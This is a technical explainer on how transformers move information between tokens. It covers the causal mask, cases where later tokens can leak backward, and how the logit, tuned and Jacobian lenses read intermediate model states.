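# Logit Lens and Attention Patterns for Tracing Influence Between Prompt Tokens

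## How a transformer moves information between tokens

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text cut into short pieces, called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. To do this, it builds up a long list of numbers for each token in the text, which comes to hold information about the token and its surroundings. Researchers commonly inspect this process in two ways. The logit lens translates the numbers into words at an intermediate stage, and attention patterns show which tokens supplied information to which others.

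Attention is the only component of a transformer that carries information from one token to another. In models that process text from left to right, a rule built into the network stops attention from carrying information back to earlier tokens. A person who reads "They met at the bank to fish" knows from the last word that the bank belongs to a river, but "fish" does not change such a model's representation at "bank", two words earlier.

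### Positions, layers and cells

Before the network runs, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens. Common words usually become one token each and rare words several. If every word of the prompt is one token, "They" is at position 1, "bank" at position 5 and "fish" at position 7.

The model looks up an embedding for each token, a vector stored in a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The embedding for "bank" is the same in a text about fishing and a text about mortgages, so the embedding alone can't distinguish the two senses. Some models encode word order by adding a vector for each position to the embedding, and others include the distance between tokens in the attention step.

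The embedding then passes through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more according to the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds it to the vector at each position. Researchers call the running total at a position its residual stream. Its length, usually written $d$, is the same at every layer.

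All these vectors fit into a grid, with one column for each position and one row for each layer. The cell at position $i$ and layer $l$ holds the residual-stream vector $x_i^l$. For the seven-token prompt, a 32-layer model fills 224 cells, plus a bottom row of embeddings. To see whether "fish" changes what the model holds at "bank", we can check whether it changes the 32 cells above the embedding at position 5. Interpretability tools often display their results on the same grid. For instance, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents a table with the top-ranked word for each position and layer.

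### One layer, step by step

Most current models begin a layer by normalising each token's vector. This usually means subtracting the mean of the vector's numbers, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and offset. Some models, such as Llama 2, skip the subtraction and only rescale. Both methods process each token's vector separately.

Attention comes next. An attention head is a unit with its own learned matrices, and a layer has several of them working side by side. From each normalised vector $\hat{x}_i$ a head computes three shorter vectors:

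$$q_i = \hat{x}_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = \hat{x}_i W_K, \qquad v_i = \hat{x}_i W_V$$

The query $q_i$ helps determine which positions $i$ reads from. The key $k_i$ helps determine how much other positions read from $i$, and the value $v_i$ is the information they receive when they do. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the head's learned matrices, the same for every position.

To work out how much position $i$ takes from position $j$, the head multiplies the query of $i$ by the key of $j$ entry by entry and sums the results. This dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way. The head divides it by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Without the division, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the scores would vary more widely as $d_k$ grows, and early in training the next step would tend to put nearly all the weight on a single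 position.

That next step is the softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{n \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_n / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight with which position $i$ reads position $j$, and $n$ runs over all the positions that $i$ may read, namely itself and those before it. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$, which brings the result back to length $d$:

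$$a_i = \Big( \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j \Big) W_O$$

The vector $a_i$ is the head's update for position $i$. The layer adds the updates from all its heads to the residual stream at that position. In the original transformer, $d$ was 512, and each layer had eight heads with queries, keys and values of length 64. Textbooks often describe the heads' outputs as being joined end to end and multiplied by one large matrix. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) shows that this is equivalent to adding separate contributions, one for each head and each position it reads. This lets us ask how much of an update at "bank" came from "met".

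The second half of the layer is the feed-forward block. It normalises the vector again, multiplies it by a matrix that usually makes it longer (2,048 numbers in the original transformer), applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to length $d$. The layer adds the result to the residual stream, and the cell for that layer is complete. In full, with $a_i^h$ for the update from head $h$ and $\text{FFN}$ for the feed-forward block:

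$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h a_i^h, \qquad x_i^l = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}\left(\text{norm}(x_i^{\text{mid}})\right)$$

The feed-forward block, normalisation and the additions process each column separately, although the feed-forward block uses the same matrices in every column. In a standard transformer, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, attention is the only component that takes input from other tokens. Any information about "met" in the column above "bank" must therefore have come through the attention weights of some head in some layer.

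Information about "met" can also reach "bank" indirectly. A head in layer 3 might copy it into the column above "at", and a head in layer 8 might then copy it to "bank". The attention weight from "bank" to "met" could be close to zero in every layer and the information would still arrive. From the second layer on, the vector a head reads at position 3 already mixes "at" with the words before it, so a position in the grid doesn't represent only the word that stands there.

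### The causal mask

The sums above run only over $j \le i$. Models enforce this limit with the causal mask. In practice a head computes all its scores at once, by stacking the queries, keys and values of every position into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$:

$$\text{head}(X) = \text{softmax}\left( \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M \right) V$$

$X$ is the matrix of normalised vectors, one row per position. $K^\top$ is the transpose of the key matrix, so $QK^\top$ contains the score of every position against every other, including later ones. The mask $M$ has 0 wherever $j \le i$ and minus infinity wherever $j > i$. The softmax works along each row, and since $e$ to the power of minus infinity is zero, every later position gets a weight of zero.

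Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose that in one head the query at "bank" scores 0 against "They", 2 against "met", 1 against "at", 0 against "the" and 2 against itself, and that it scores 0 against "to" and 3 against "fish". Without a mask, "fish" would take about half of the total weight, more than any other word. The mask replaces the last two scores with minus infinity, and the head shares out the weight among the words that remain:

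| Position read by "bank" | They | met | at | the | bank | to | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Weight without the mask | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Weight with the mask | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |

The mask is there because of how the model is trained. The model learns by predicting the next token at every position in a text at once, and the task would be trivial if position 5 could read the token at position 6. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, says the mask is needed to prevent "leftward information flow". The paper also describes an encoder, a part of the network without this mask, in which every position can read every other. Some later models don't use the mask in any layer, so in them the position of "bank" can also read the words that come after it.

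Because of the mask, word order determines which context a column can use. In Jurafsky and Martin's example "I walked along the pond, and noticed one of the trees along the bank", the helpful word "pond" comes before "bank", so the column above "bank" can attend to it. They also describe a chicken that didn't cross the road "because it was too tired" or "too wide". The final word determines what "it" refers to, but the column above "it" cannot attend to that word. They suggest that the model's representation at "it" might have aspects of both the chicken and the road. Similarly, in "They met at the bank to fish", the word "fish" comes too late for the column above "bank" to use.

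### From the top row to a prediction

At the top of the stack the model normalises each column's vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with $d$ rows and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a list of scores, called logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$P(t_{i+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_i) = \text{softmax}\left( \text{norm}(x_i^L) \, W_U \right)$$

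$L$ is the last layer and $t_i$ is the token at position $i$. Many models use the transpose of the embedding table as the unembedding.

The output at position $i$ is a prediction of token $i+1$. For example, the top cell above "the" gives probabilities for the next word, including "bank". A model generating text uses only the output at the last position, but it computes a top cell for every earlier position too. Cells near the bottom of a column therefore mostly represent the token at that position, while cells near the top usually represent the token expected next. If a cell above "bank" decodes to a word related to water, that word may be a prediction of what follows "bank", computed without information from any later tokens.

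### What counts as influence

A token influences another part of the computation if changing the token would change that part. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines a model as influenced by a set of tokens if removing them would substantially affect the text it generates. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest test, which is to delete one token, run the model again and compare the probability it gives to a chosen word. If the probability does not change, the token had no influence on that prediction.

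The same test works on a cell. We can measure the influence of "fish" on "bank" by running the model on the original prompt and on "They met at the bank to borrow", keeping everything else fixed, and subtracting the vectors at position 5, layer by layer. Replacing a token is often cleaner than deleting one, because a deletion in the middle of a prompt shifts every later token by one place and may leave an ungrammatical sentence. But the result depends on the replacement. Swapping "fish" for "swim" could leave the rest of a computation almost unchanged when "borrow" would change it much more, so one small difference is weak evidence that a token never matters.

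A cell can correlate with a later word that does not influence it in this sense. Over a large collection of texts, the cells above "bank" might well look more river-like in sentences that later mention fishing, because those sentences also tend to mention rods or boats before "bank", and such words shape both the cell and the continuation. But replacing "fish" in any one of these sentences does not change the cell above "bank".

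A cell can contain information that the model doesn't use. Information is readable if a lens or a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors) can decode it from the cell. It is used if changing it there changes what the model does. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), applies this standard to a single unit that responds to the word "blue". The unit should be active on "blue" and close to silent elsewhere, and turning it up or down should also shift the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. A successful readout also doesn't show where the information came from. Information about water in a cell above "bank" could come from an earlier word or from how "bank" appeared in the training data.

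An attention weight is only a multiplier, so diagrams that draw thicker lines between words for larger weights, as most do, can mislead readers about how much each token contributes. Cunningham and Muça Cirone split a token's contribution to an attention update into three factors: its weight, the length of its vector relative to the length of the whole update, and how closely the vector's direction matches the update's. A heavily weighted token with a short vector adds little, and one whose vector points the opposite way cancels part of what the other tokens add. Because the weights in a row must sum to 1, a head has to assign weight even when no position has anything useful, and much of it often goes to the first token. Even a large contribution to one update may have no effect on the output if later layers don't use it.

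The logit lens takes the vector at one token position after an intermediate layer, skips the remaining layers, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. An attention pattern is the full table of weights $\alpha_{ij}$ between token positions for one head, with a row for each position that receives information and a column for each position it receives information from.

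## Whether a later token can change an earlier position

In "They met at the bank to fish", the causal mask stops "bank" from attending to "fish". The mask only controls attention, so an argument that replacing "fish" with "borrow" leaves every cell above "bank" unchanged must also cover the rest of the network. A few real models contain parts for which this argument fails.

### The proof

In a decoder-only model, a later token cannot change an earlier position, because every layer is masked. Only attention moves information between positions, and the mask gives later positions a weight of exactly zero.

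We show by induction on the layer $l$ that the cell $x_i^l$ depends only on the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_i$. We start at the bottom row of the grid, where $x_i^0$ is the embedding of $t_i$, plus a vector for position $i$ in some models, so the only token it depends on is $t_i$.

Now suppose that the claim holds for every cell in row $l-1$. A head at position $i$ computes its query from $x_i^{l-1}$, and it uses keys and values from the cells $x_j^{l-1}$ with $j \le i$. By assumption, each of those cells depends only on tokens up to $j$, and so only on tokens up to $i$. The softmax divides by a sum that also stops at $i$, so the scores of later positions don't enter through the denominator either. The head's update at position $i$ therefore depends only on $t_1, \dots, t_i$. The layer adds this update to $x_i^{l-1}$ and applies the feed-forward block, and both steps use position $i$ alone. In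 short, each layer computes

$$x_i^l = F^l\left(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1}\right)$$

for some fixed function $F^l$, and nothing to the right of $i$ appears in the brackets. The claim holds for the bottom row and carries over from each row to the next, so it holds for the whole grid. This also rules out roundabout routes. Information from "fish" can move up its own column or to the right, and no sequence of such moves leads to "bank".

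In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same premises to prove a related theorem about small changes. If no chain of attention weights leads from a stretch of the prompt to a position, the derivative of that position's state with respect to the stretch is zero. They verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The induction above also covers larger changes, such as swapping one word for another.

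The result applies to tokens, though, rather than letters. Adding letters to the end of a prompt can change an earlier token, because the tokeniser may split the last word differently.

Text generation relies on this property. When a model adds a token, the software normally keeps the keys and values of all earlier positions in memory (the KV cache) and computes only the new column. If the new token changed the earlier cells, the stored keys and values would be out of date. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, describe generation with and without the cache as mathematically equivalent, although rounding makes the two differ in practice.

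### A worked example with one head

Suppose a single head processes only the words "bank to fish", and each value is one number instead of a vector. The query at "bank" scores 0 against "bank", 0 against "to" and $\ln 3$ against "fish". The values at the three words are 0, 0 and 10.

Without a mask, the softmax turns the scores into $e^0 = 1$, $e^0 = 1$ and $e^{\ln 3} = 3$ and divides each by their total, 5. The head's output at "bank" is $0.2 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 10 = 6$. If "fish" is replaced with "borrow", which has the same key but a value of −10, the output becomes −6. With the mask, "bank" can attend only to itself, so the output is 0 with either "fish" or "borrow".

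| | Weights on "bank", "to" and the last word | Output at "bank" with "fish" | Output at "bank" with "borrow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the mask | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 6 | −6 |
| With the mask | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even without the mask, the attention weights are the same for "fish" and "borrow" because the two words have the same key. Someone who compared only the attention patterns would miss that the output had changed sign.

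### Testing the result on real models

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this property in *The Mask Is Not the Model*. They ran a model on two random sequences of 48 tokens that differed only in the last token, recorded the output of every layer, and took the largest difference at any earlier position. In all eight public models in their main survey, the difference was exactly zero at every layer. A correct implementation does identical arithmetic on the earlier positions in both runs, so even the last digit should match.

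A result of zero is informative only if the test could have found something. To check that it could, Kim and colleagues planted in the eight models 192 faults that let information flow backwards, and the test traced every one to the right layer. The test also returned zero everywhere on three further models, from the Falcon-H1 family, but it missed all the faults planted in them. As loaded on the researchers' machine, these models produced the same output whatever the input.

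Two of the eight models contain no attention. They use recurrent layers, which carry a running summary from each position to the next. Hybrid models combine such layers with attention. In both kinds of model, information can cross positions without attention, but a later token still can't change an earlier position because the summary also travels from left to right. The proof only requires that no operation pass information from a later position to an earlier one.

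A software bug can break this rule. Kim and colleagues found one in the code for two released hybrid models, Zamba2-1.2B and Nemotron-H-8B, which process text in chunks of 256 and 128 tokens. The code summed over the wrong axis when it passed information between chunks, so a later token could influence earlier positions even though every attention mask in both models is correct. In Nemotron-H, changing the last token had no effect on earlier states in sequences of up to 128 tokens, but in a sequence of 192 tokens it changed them by as much as 0.74. Correcting the faulty lines reduced the difference to exactly zero. The bug is in the standard PyTorch code, which runs when a faster optional version is missing. They couldn't test the faster version.

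### Routing that makes tokens compete

Some models, by design, let a later token change an earlier position through the feed-forward block. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several smaller feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Usually the router scores the experts for one token at a time and picks those with the highest scores. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) points out that this "token-choice" routing preserves causality, since each token's experts depend only on its own vector.

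In expert-choice routing, each expert selects the $k$ highest-scoring tokens from the whole sequence, so a later token can displace an earlier one. *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of selection to save computation. In some layers, only the $k$ highest-scoring tokens go through attention and the feed-forward block, and the rest skip both.

Suppose such a layer has two places and the router scores "bank" at 0.5, "to" at 0.7 and "fish" at 0.3, so "bank" and "to" get the places. If we replace "fish" with "borrow", which the router scores at 0.9, "bank" loses its place and skips the layer. Its cell then differs from the original run's, even though "bank" had no attention weight on "borrow".

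How much information can travel this way? Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, worked out a lower bound on the capacity of expert-choice routing. If there are $N$ experts in a layer and each token goes to $K$ of them on average, the pattern of assignments can carry more than

$$K \log_2 \frac{1-R}{R} \ \text{ bits per token}, \qquad R = \frac{K}{N}$$

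With 16 experts and two per token, the expert assignments can carry about 5.6 bits per token in each layer, or 50 bits over nine layers. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so the assignments could in principle encode exactly which token follows each position.

Wang and colleagues also found signs that models learn to use the leak during training. They trained a two-billion-parameter model and varied how many tokens each expert chose from. With groups of 512 tokens, where the leak should be easiest to use, the loss was about 10% lower than normal. Shuffling tokens between groups before the selection largely removed this advantage, which should have remained if the model had simply become better at predicting text.

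During generation the later tokens don't exist yet, so these models need another way to assign places. Raposo and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict from a token's own vector whether it would be among the top $k$, and the predictions quickly reached 99% accuracy. When the predictor assigns the places, later tokens no longer influence earlier positions. Whether they can do so in the same trained model therefore depends on whether the software ranks the whole prompt or uses the predictor. Another solution is to rank the current tokens of several texts against each other. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) notes that this preserves causality within each text but makes the result depend on whatever else is in the batch, possibly another user's prompt.

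Most current mixture-of-experts models avoid the problem by choosing the top experts separately for each token. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) describes this token-choice routing as the de facto standard in modern language models. Even so, an expert may have limited room, in which case the software drops the surplus tokens. According to Raposo and colleagues, earlier tokens often get priority, and under that rule a later token can't displace an earlier one. It could if the software kept the highest-scoring tokens instead.

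### Differences that come from rounding

People who run this comparison often do see earlier positions change because of rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. For instance, on a computer $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. In software for running models, the order depends partly on the size of the matrices, which grows with a longer prompt or a fuller batch.

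In 2024 a GitHub user, Optimox, compared a model's outputs for a short input with its outputs at the same positions for a longer one, and in one case found that only about 2% of the numbers were exactly equal. Optimox asked whether the last token affected all the previous ones. Someone replied that the differences came from rounding in matrix multiplications of different sizes, and recommended comparing the numbers within a tolerance.

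Such tiny differences can change the text a model writes. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports a test in which a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token, and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that the physicist Richard Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". The answers differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size varies with traffic, and batch size affects the order in which numbers are added. With code that fixes this order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

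Zeng, Li and Cong (2026), in *To Explore The Strange New World Beyond Data Distribution*, instead interpret such non-determinism as "future states modifying past representations". The Feynman experiment counts against this interpretation. All the runs had the same prompt and the same first 102 tokens, so differences in later tokens could not have caused the first split. The new code also removed the variation without changing the model's weights or mask.

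Numerical precision also matters. Chodavarapu and Xu compared generation with and without the KV cache on three models. The two versions always ended up producing different text with 16-bit numbers, but chose the same tokens with 32-bit numbers.

For a clean measurement, it's best to replace the later token with another single token, which keeps the sequence length the same, and to run both prompts in 32-bit precision with the same batch size. If a tiny difference remains, one can make a larger change to the later token and see whether the difference grows. Kim and colleagues did this by adding increasingly strong noise to the later token's embedding. As the noise grew 10,000-fold, the shift in Zamba2's earlier states rose from about 0.000025 to 0.0075. In a Granite model, the shift stayed near 0.000014, which they attributed to rounding.

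### What the two methods show at "bank"

In a model where the proof holds, both methods correctly show that "fish" has no influence on the earlier position "bank". In every head's attention pattern, all entries above the diagonal are zero, including the one in the row for "bank" and the column for "fish". With the logit lens, the words and probabilities at "bank" are the same at every layer whether the prompt ends in "fish" or "borrow".

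The zeros in the attention pattern are weaker evidence, because the mask produces them regardless of what the rest of the model does. They would also appear in the faulty Nemotron-H code and in a Mixture-of-Depths model that ranks the whole prompt, even though the cell above "bank" can change there. Kim and colleagues tried checking attention masks to find the 192 faults they had planted, and found none of them. Comparing lens columns from two runs can detect backward influence, because any backward route that changes the cell can also change what the lens decodes from it. The comparison should use the full list of scores, or preferably the vectors themselves, because a small change may leave the top word the same. A lens column from a single run can't show whether a later token changed the cell, because a word like "river" may appear above "bank" in both prompts.

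*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) presents a viewer that makes this kind of comparison easy. The viewer shows the lens's top word in every cell, lets the user edit one cell, and shades the cells that change. In one example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Replacing "Texas" with "California" in a cell above "Dallas" changes the answer from Austin to Sacramento, and only cells above and to the right of the edit change.

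### Three questions about earlier and later tokens

Someone who asks how a later token influences earlier positions may mean to ask a different question, and which method to use depends on that question.

**(a) Which earlier tokens influence the later position?** This is the usual direction of influence, for example from "bank" to "fish". Attention patterns are the natural place to start, because the row for "fish" shows how much each head attends to "bank". The lens can decode what the cells above "fish" contain, but it doesn't show where that content came from. Attention weights alone don't establish influence, since Xu and colleagues prove that a head can put almost all its weight on a token without passing on any change in that token. Replacing "bank" and measuring what happens at "fish" tests the influence directly.

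**(b) Does an earlier position anticipate the later token?** The logit lens can help answer this question because it decodes a cell into candidate next words, which may include "fish" before the model has read it. For instance, Zahedi and colleagues used lenses to show that a chat model's top decoded word is often the correct answer before the model writes any reasoning. Attention patterns can't show anticipation, because the attention weight from the earlier position to the later one is always zero. Anticipation doesn't require influence from the later token. If the model wrote "fish", the earlier state may have helped to produce it, and if a user typed it, the prediction happened to be correct.

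**(c) How does a later token alter an earlier state when attention runs both ways?** With two-way attention, entries above the diagonal can be greater than zero, so the lens column at "bank" can change when "fish" does. Attention patterns show which heads at "bank" attend to "fish", and comparing lens columns shows how the decoded words change. Whether a later token has this effect can depend on the part of the text. In DiffusionGemma, a model that revises a whole block of text over repeated passes, later tokens in the block can influence earlier ones. However, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model computes the prompt's keys and values once and keeps them fixed while it revises the block.

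## What the logit lens reads

The logit lens treats a cell from the middle of the network as if it came from the top layer, and a single reading describes what that cell contains. We need a second run with a changed prompt to find out whether a particular token influenced those contents.

### The formula, with two numbers per cell

Papers on the lens usually write the cell as a column of numbers $h$, which puts the unembedding on the left, with one row for every token:

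$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U \, \text{norm}(h)\right)$$

At the last layer, the logit lens reading is the model's output. At a lower layer, the final state would be $h$ plus the updates from the remaining layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens sets those updates to zero. It gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

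Suppose that a cell holds only two numbers and the vocabulary has three words. The unembedding rows are (0, 2) for "Austin", (2, 0) for "Dallas" and (1, 1) for "Texas", and we leave out the normalisation to keep the arithmetic simple. If the cell holds (1, 0), "Dallas" scores 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2. The next layer then adds (−0.5, 1.5), and the cell holds (0.5, 1.5):

| | Score at (1, 0) | Probability | Score at (0.5, 1.5) | Probability |
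|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Dallas | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Texas | 1 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.24 |

The top word changes from "Dallas" to "Austin". The score for "Texas" doubles while its probability stays the same, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

### The same reading from different sources

If this cell is above the last word of "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the update (−0.5, 1.5) could have come from a head that read the column above "Dallas", a head that read the column above "capital", or the feed-forward block, which reads only its own column. It could also be the sum of (−0.5, 0.5) from "Dallas" and (0, 1) from "capital". In every case the cell ends up at (0.5, 1.5) and the lens gives "Austin" 0.67, so the reading doesn't show where the update came from.

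We can get closer by decoding the update instead of the cell. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this direct logit attribution and contrasts it with the logit lens's aggregate view. In the example, the update alone scores 3 for "Austin", −1 for "Dallas" and 1 for "Texas", which is the change in the table. Decoding each head's and feed-forward block's output separately shows which of them wrote the update. Splitting a head's update by the positions it read, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone do, also shows which column the update came from, though that column may already mix several words. Decoding updates is less dependable than decoding cells, however. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) warns that outputs from inside a layer may fit the vocabulary's coordinates less well than the residual stream does.

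### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The method comes from the blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), which applied the output step to the intermediate layers of GPT-2, whose largest version has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per cell. In the earliest layers, the top words were sometimes nonsense. In later layers, they tended to be words of the right kind, such as the right part of speech, and then better guesses that gradually converged on the final output, often long before the last layer. For example, the top continuation of "We train GPT-3, an aut" was first "oreceptor" and later "oregressive", which correctly completes "autoregressive".

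In one example, the first sentence of the text mentioned people who say "plasma" to mean a state of matter. The second began "Other times, when people say", and the model correctly predicted "plasma" next. The word became the lens's top prediction only in the very last layers, even though the repetition is obvious in the text. The model may have copied the word from the first sentence, but the lens can't confirm this because it shows only the layer at which the word appears. To test for copying, we would have to change the first "plasma" and see whether the prediction changes with it.

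nostalgebraist never meant the lens to show where information comes from. Most earlier work had studied what attention was looking at. The post describes the lens as showing what GPT "believes" after each step, "rather than how it updates that belief inside the step". It also warns that the cells probably contain other information that scores over tokens can't bring out.

The logit lens needs intermediate cells to use the same coordinates as the final ones, and nothing in the architecture guarantees this. nostalgebraist noted that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same output. In our example, a quarter turn takes (1, 0) to (0, 1), which the lens decodes as "Austin" with probability 0.67 instead of "Dallas", although the cell has lost no information. Two things discourage such rotations. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so it is easiest for a layer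 to leave the vector unchanged. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

### Where the logit lens fails

These pressures are weak in the early layers, which are furthest from the output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the logit lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on the unstated step "Mars". They found both words in the upper layers, but below about 58% of the model's depth the lens returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

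In some models the problem extends to much later layers. Belrose and colleagues found nothing interpretable in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top word was often the input token itself in more than half the layers. They also found that the lens gives some words too much probability regardless of the text. They measured this bias with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. It was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model.

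The lens works well on some much larger recent models. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, with a row of meaningless dots between the question and the answer. In the cells above the dots, the logit lens decoded the two numbers and then their sum. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, the lens still decoded the two numbers but not the sum. Brauer et al. used only the upper half of the layers to recover these numbers automatically, because the lens is more reliable there.

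Any lens that uses the vocabulary has other limits. A concept without its own token appears in pieces, if at all. "Blackmail" can show up as "black", which a reader might not recognise. The lens also can't show computation in the attention patterns, as Brauer and colleagues stress. A token may change which position a head reads from, and the lens shows this only through the information the head brings back. If the old and new positions supply much the same information, the reading stays the same.

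A word can also rank high in intermediate layers without becoming the final prediction. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan et al., 2026) describes a workshop where a philosophy student gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer ranked "co" first, presumably as the start of "copilot".

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy was to learn a correction for each layer. Their tuned lens multiplies the cell by a matrix $A_l$ and adds a vector $b_l$ before the usual decoding:

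$$\text{tuned}_l(h) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U \, \text{norm}(A_l h + b_l)\right)$$

The matrix can undo a rotation like the one above, and the vector adds what the skipped layers would add on average. Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final output.

On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens did and had far less bias. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it. Belrose and colleagues also removed directions from the models' hidden states and found that those with the most influence on the lens's predictions tended to influence the models' output as well.

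Training a lens to predict the final output can obscure intermediate steps, because the objective rewards accurate guesses even when they rely on regularities that the model doesn't use. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the depth onwards, displacing "Mars". Gurnee and colleagues also found that in the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from $b_l$, a vector that is the same for every prompt and so can't reflect what any particular token contributed.

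### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which also applies a matrix to the cell but obtains it by measuring effects. If we nudge a cell slightly, the final states at its own position and at later ones shift slightly in response. The Jacobian is the table of these responses: each entry gives the change in one number of a final state per unit of change in one number of the cell. The lens uses the average of many such tables:

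$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\,i,\; k \ge i,\; \text{prompt}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_k^L}{\partial h_i^l} \right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_l h)\right)$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the cell at position $i$ and layer $l$, and $h_k^L$ is the final state at the same position or a later one. The average is over 1,000 ordinary texts of 128 tokens each. If we replace $J_l$ with the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, we get the logit lens.

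Suppose the remaining layers always rotate a state a quarter turn clockwise, so that (0, 1) becomes (1, 0). The logit lens decodes a cell holding (0, 1) as "Austin". The Jacobian of a rotation is the rotation itself, so $J_l h$ is (1, 0), and the J-lens gives "Dallas", the word the model will output.

Averaging over later positions lets the J-lens pick up words that the model might say at some point but is not about to say next. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the top answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps worked on 70% of 50 similar prompts in Sonnet 4.5 and on 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. On six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate word, the J-lens found that word more reliably than either of the other lenses, though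 its lead over the logit lens was small on two of them. Zahedi and colleagues also report that the logit lens finds the intermediate word "Texas" at the token "Dallas", but only in late layers.

The J-lens takes more effort than the logit lens and doesn't always give better results. In Brauer and colleagues' sums on DeepSeek V3, the two lenses picked out the same cells, with accuracy within two percentage points. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, used lenses to look for hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had planted in a model, and found that the J-lens doesn't always help where the logit lens already ranks the right word first. An attempt to reproduce the method on GPT-2 failed, according to the forum post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*.

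The J-lens readings are also mostly noise in the first third of the layers. In later layers, the lens may show "spider", "legs" and "eight" together without showing how they relate. The few word directions active in a cell at one time account for at most 10% of the variation in the cells. A model can also use information that never appears in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to continue a text with lines of fixed width. It broke the lines at about the right column, which requires keeping track of the characters, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When they asked for the character count instead, numbers appeared at 20 positions.

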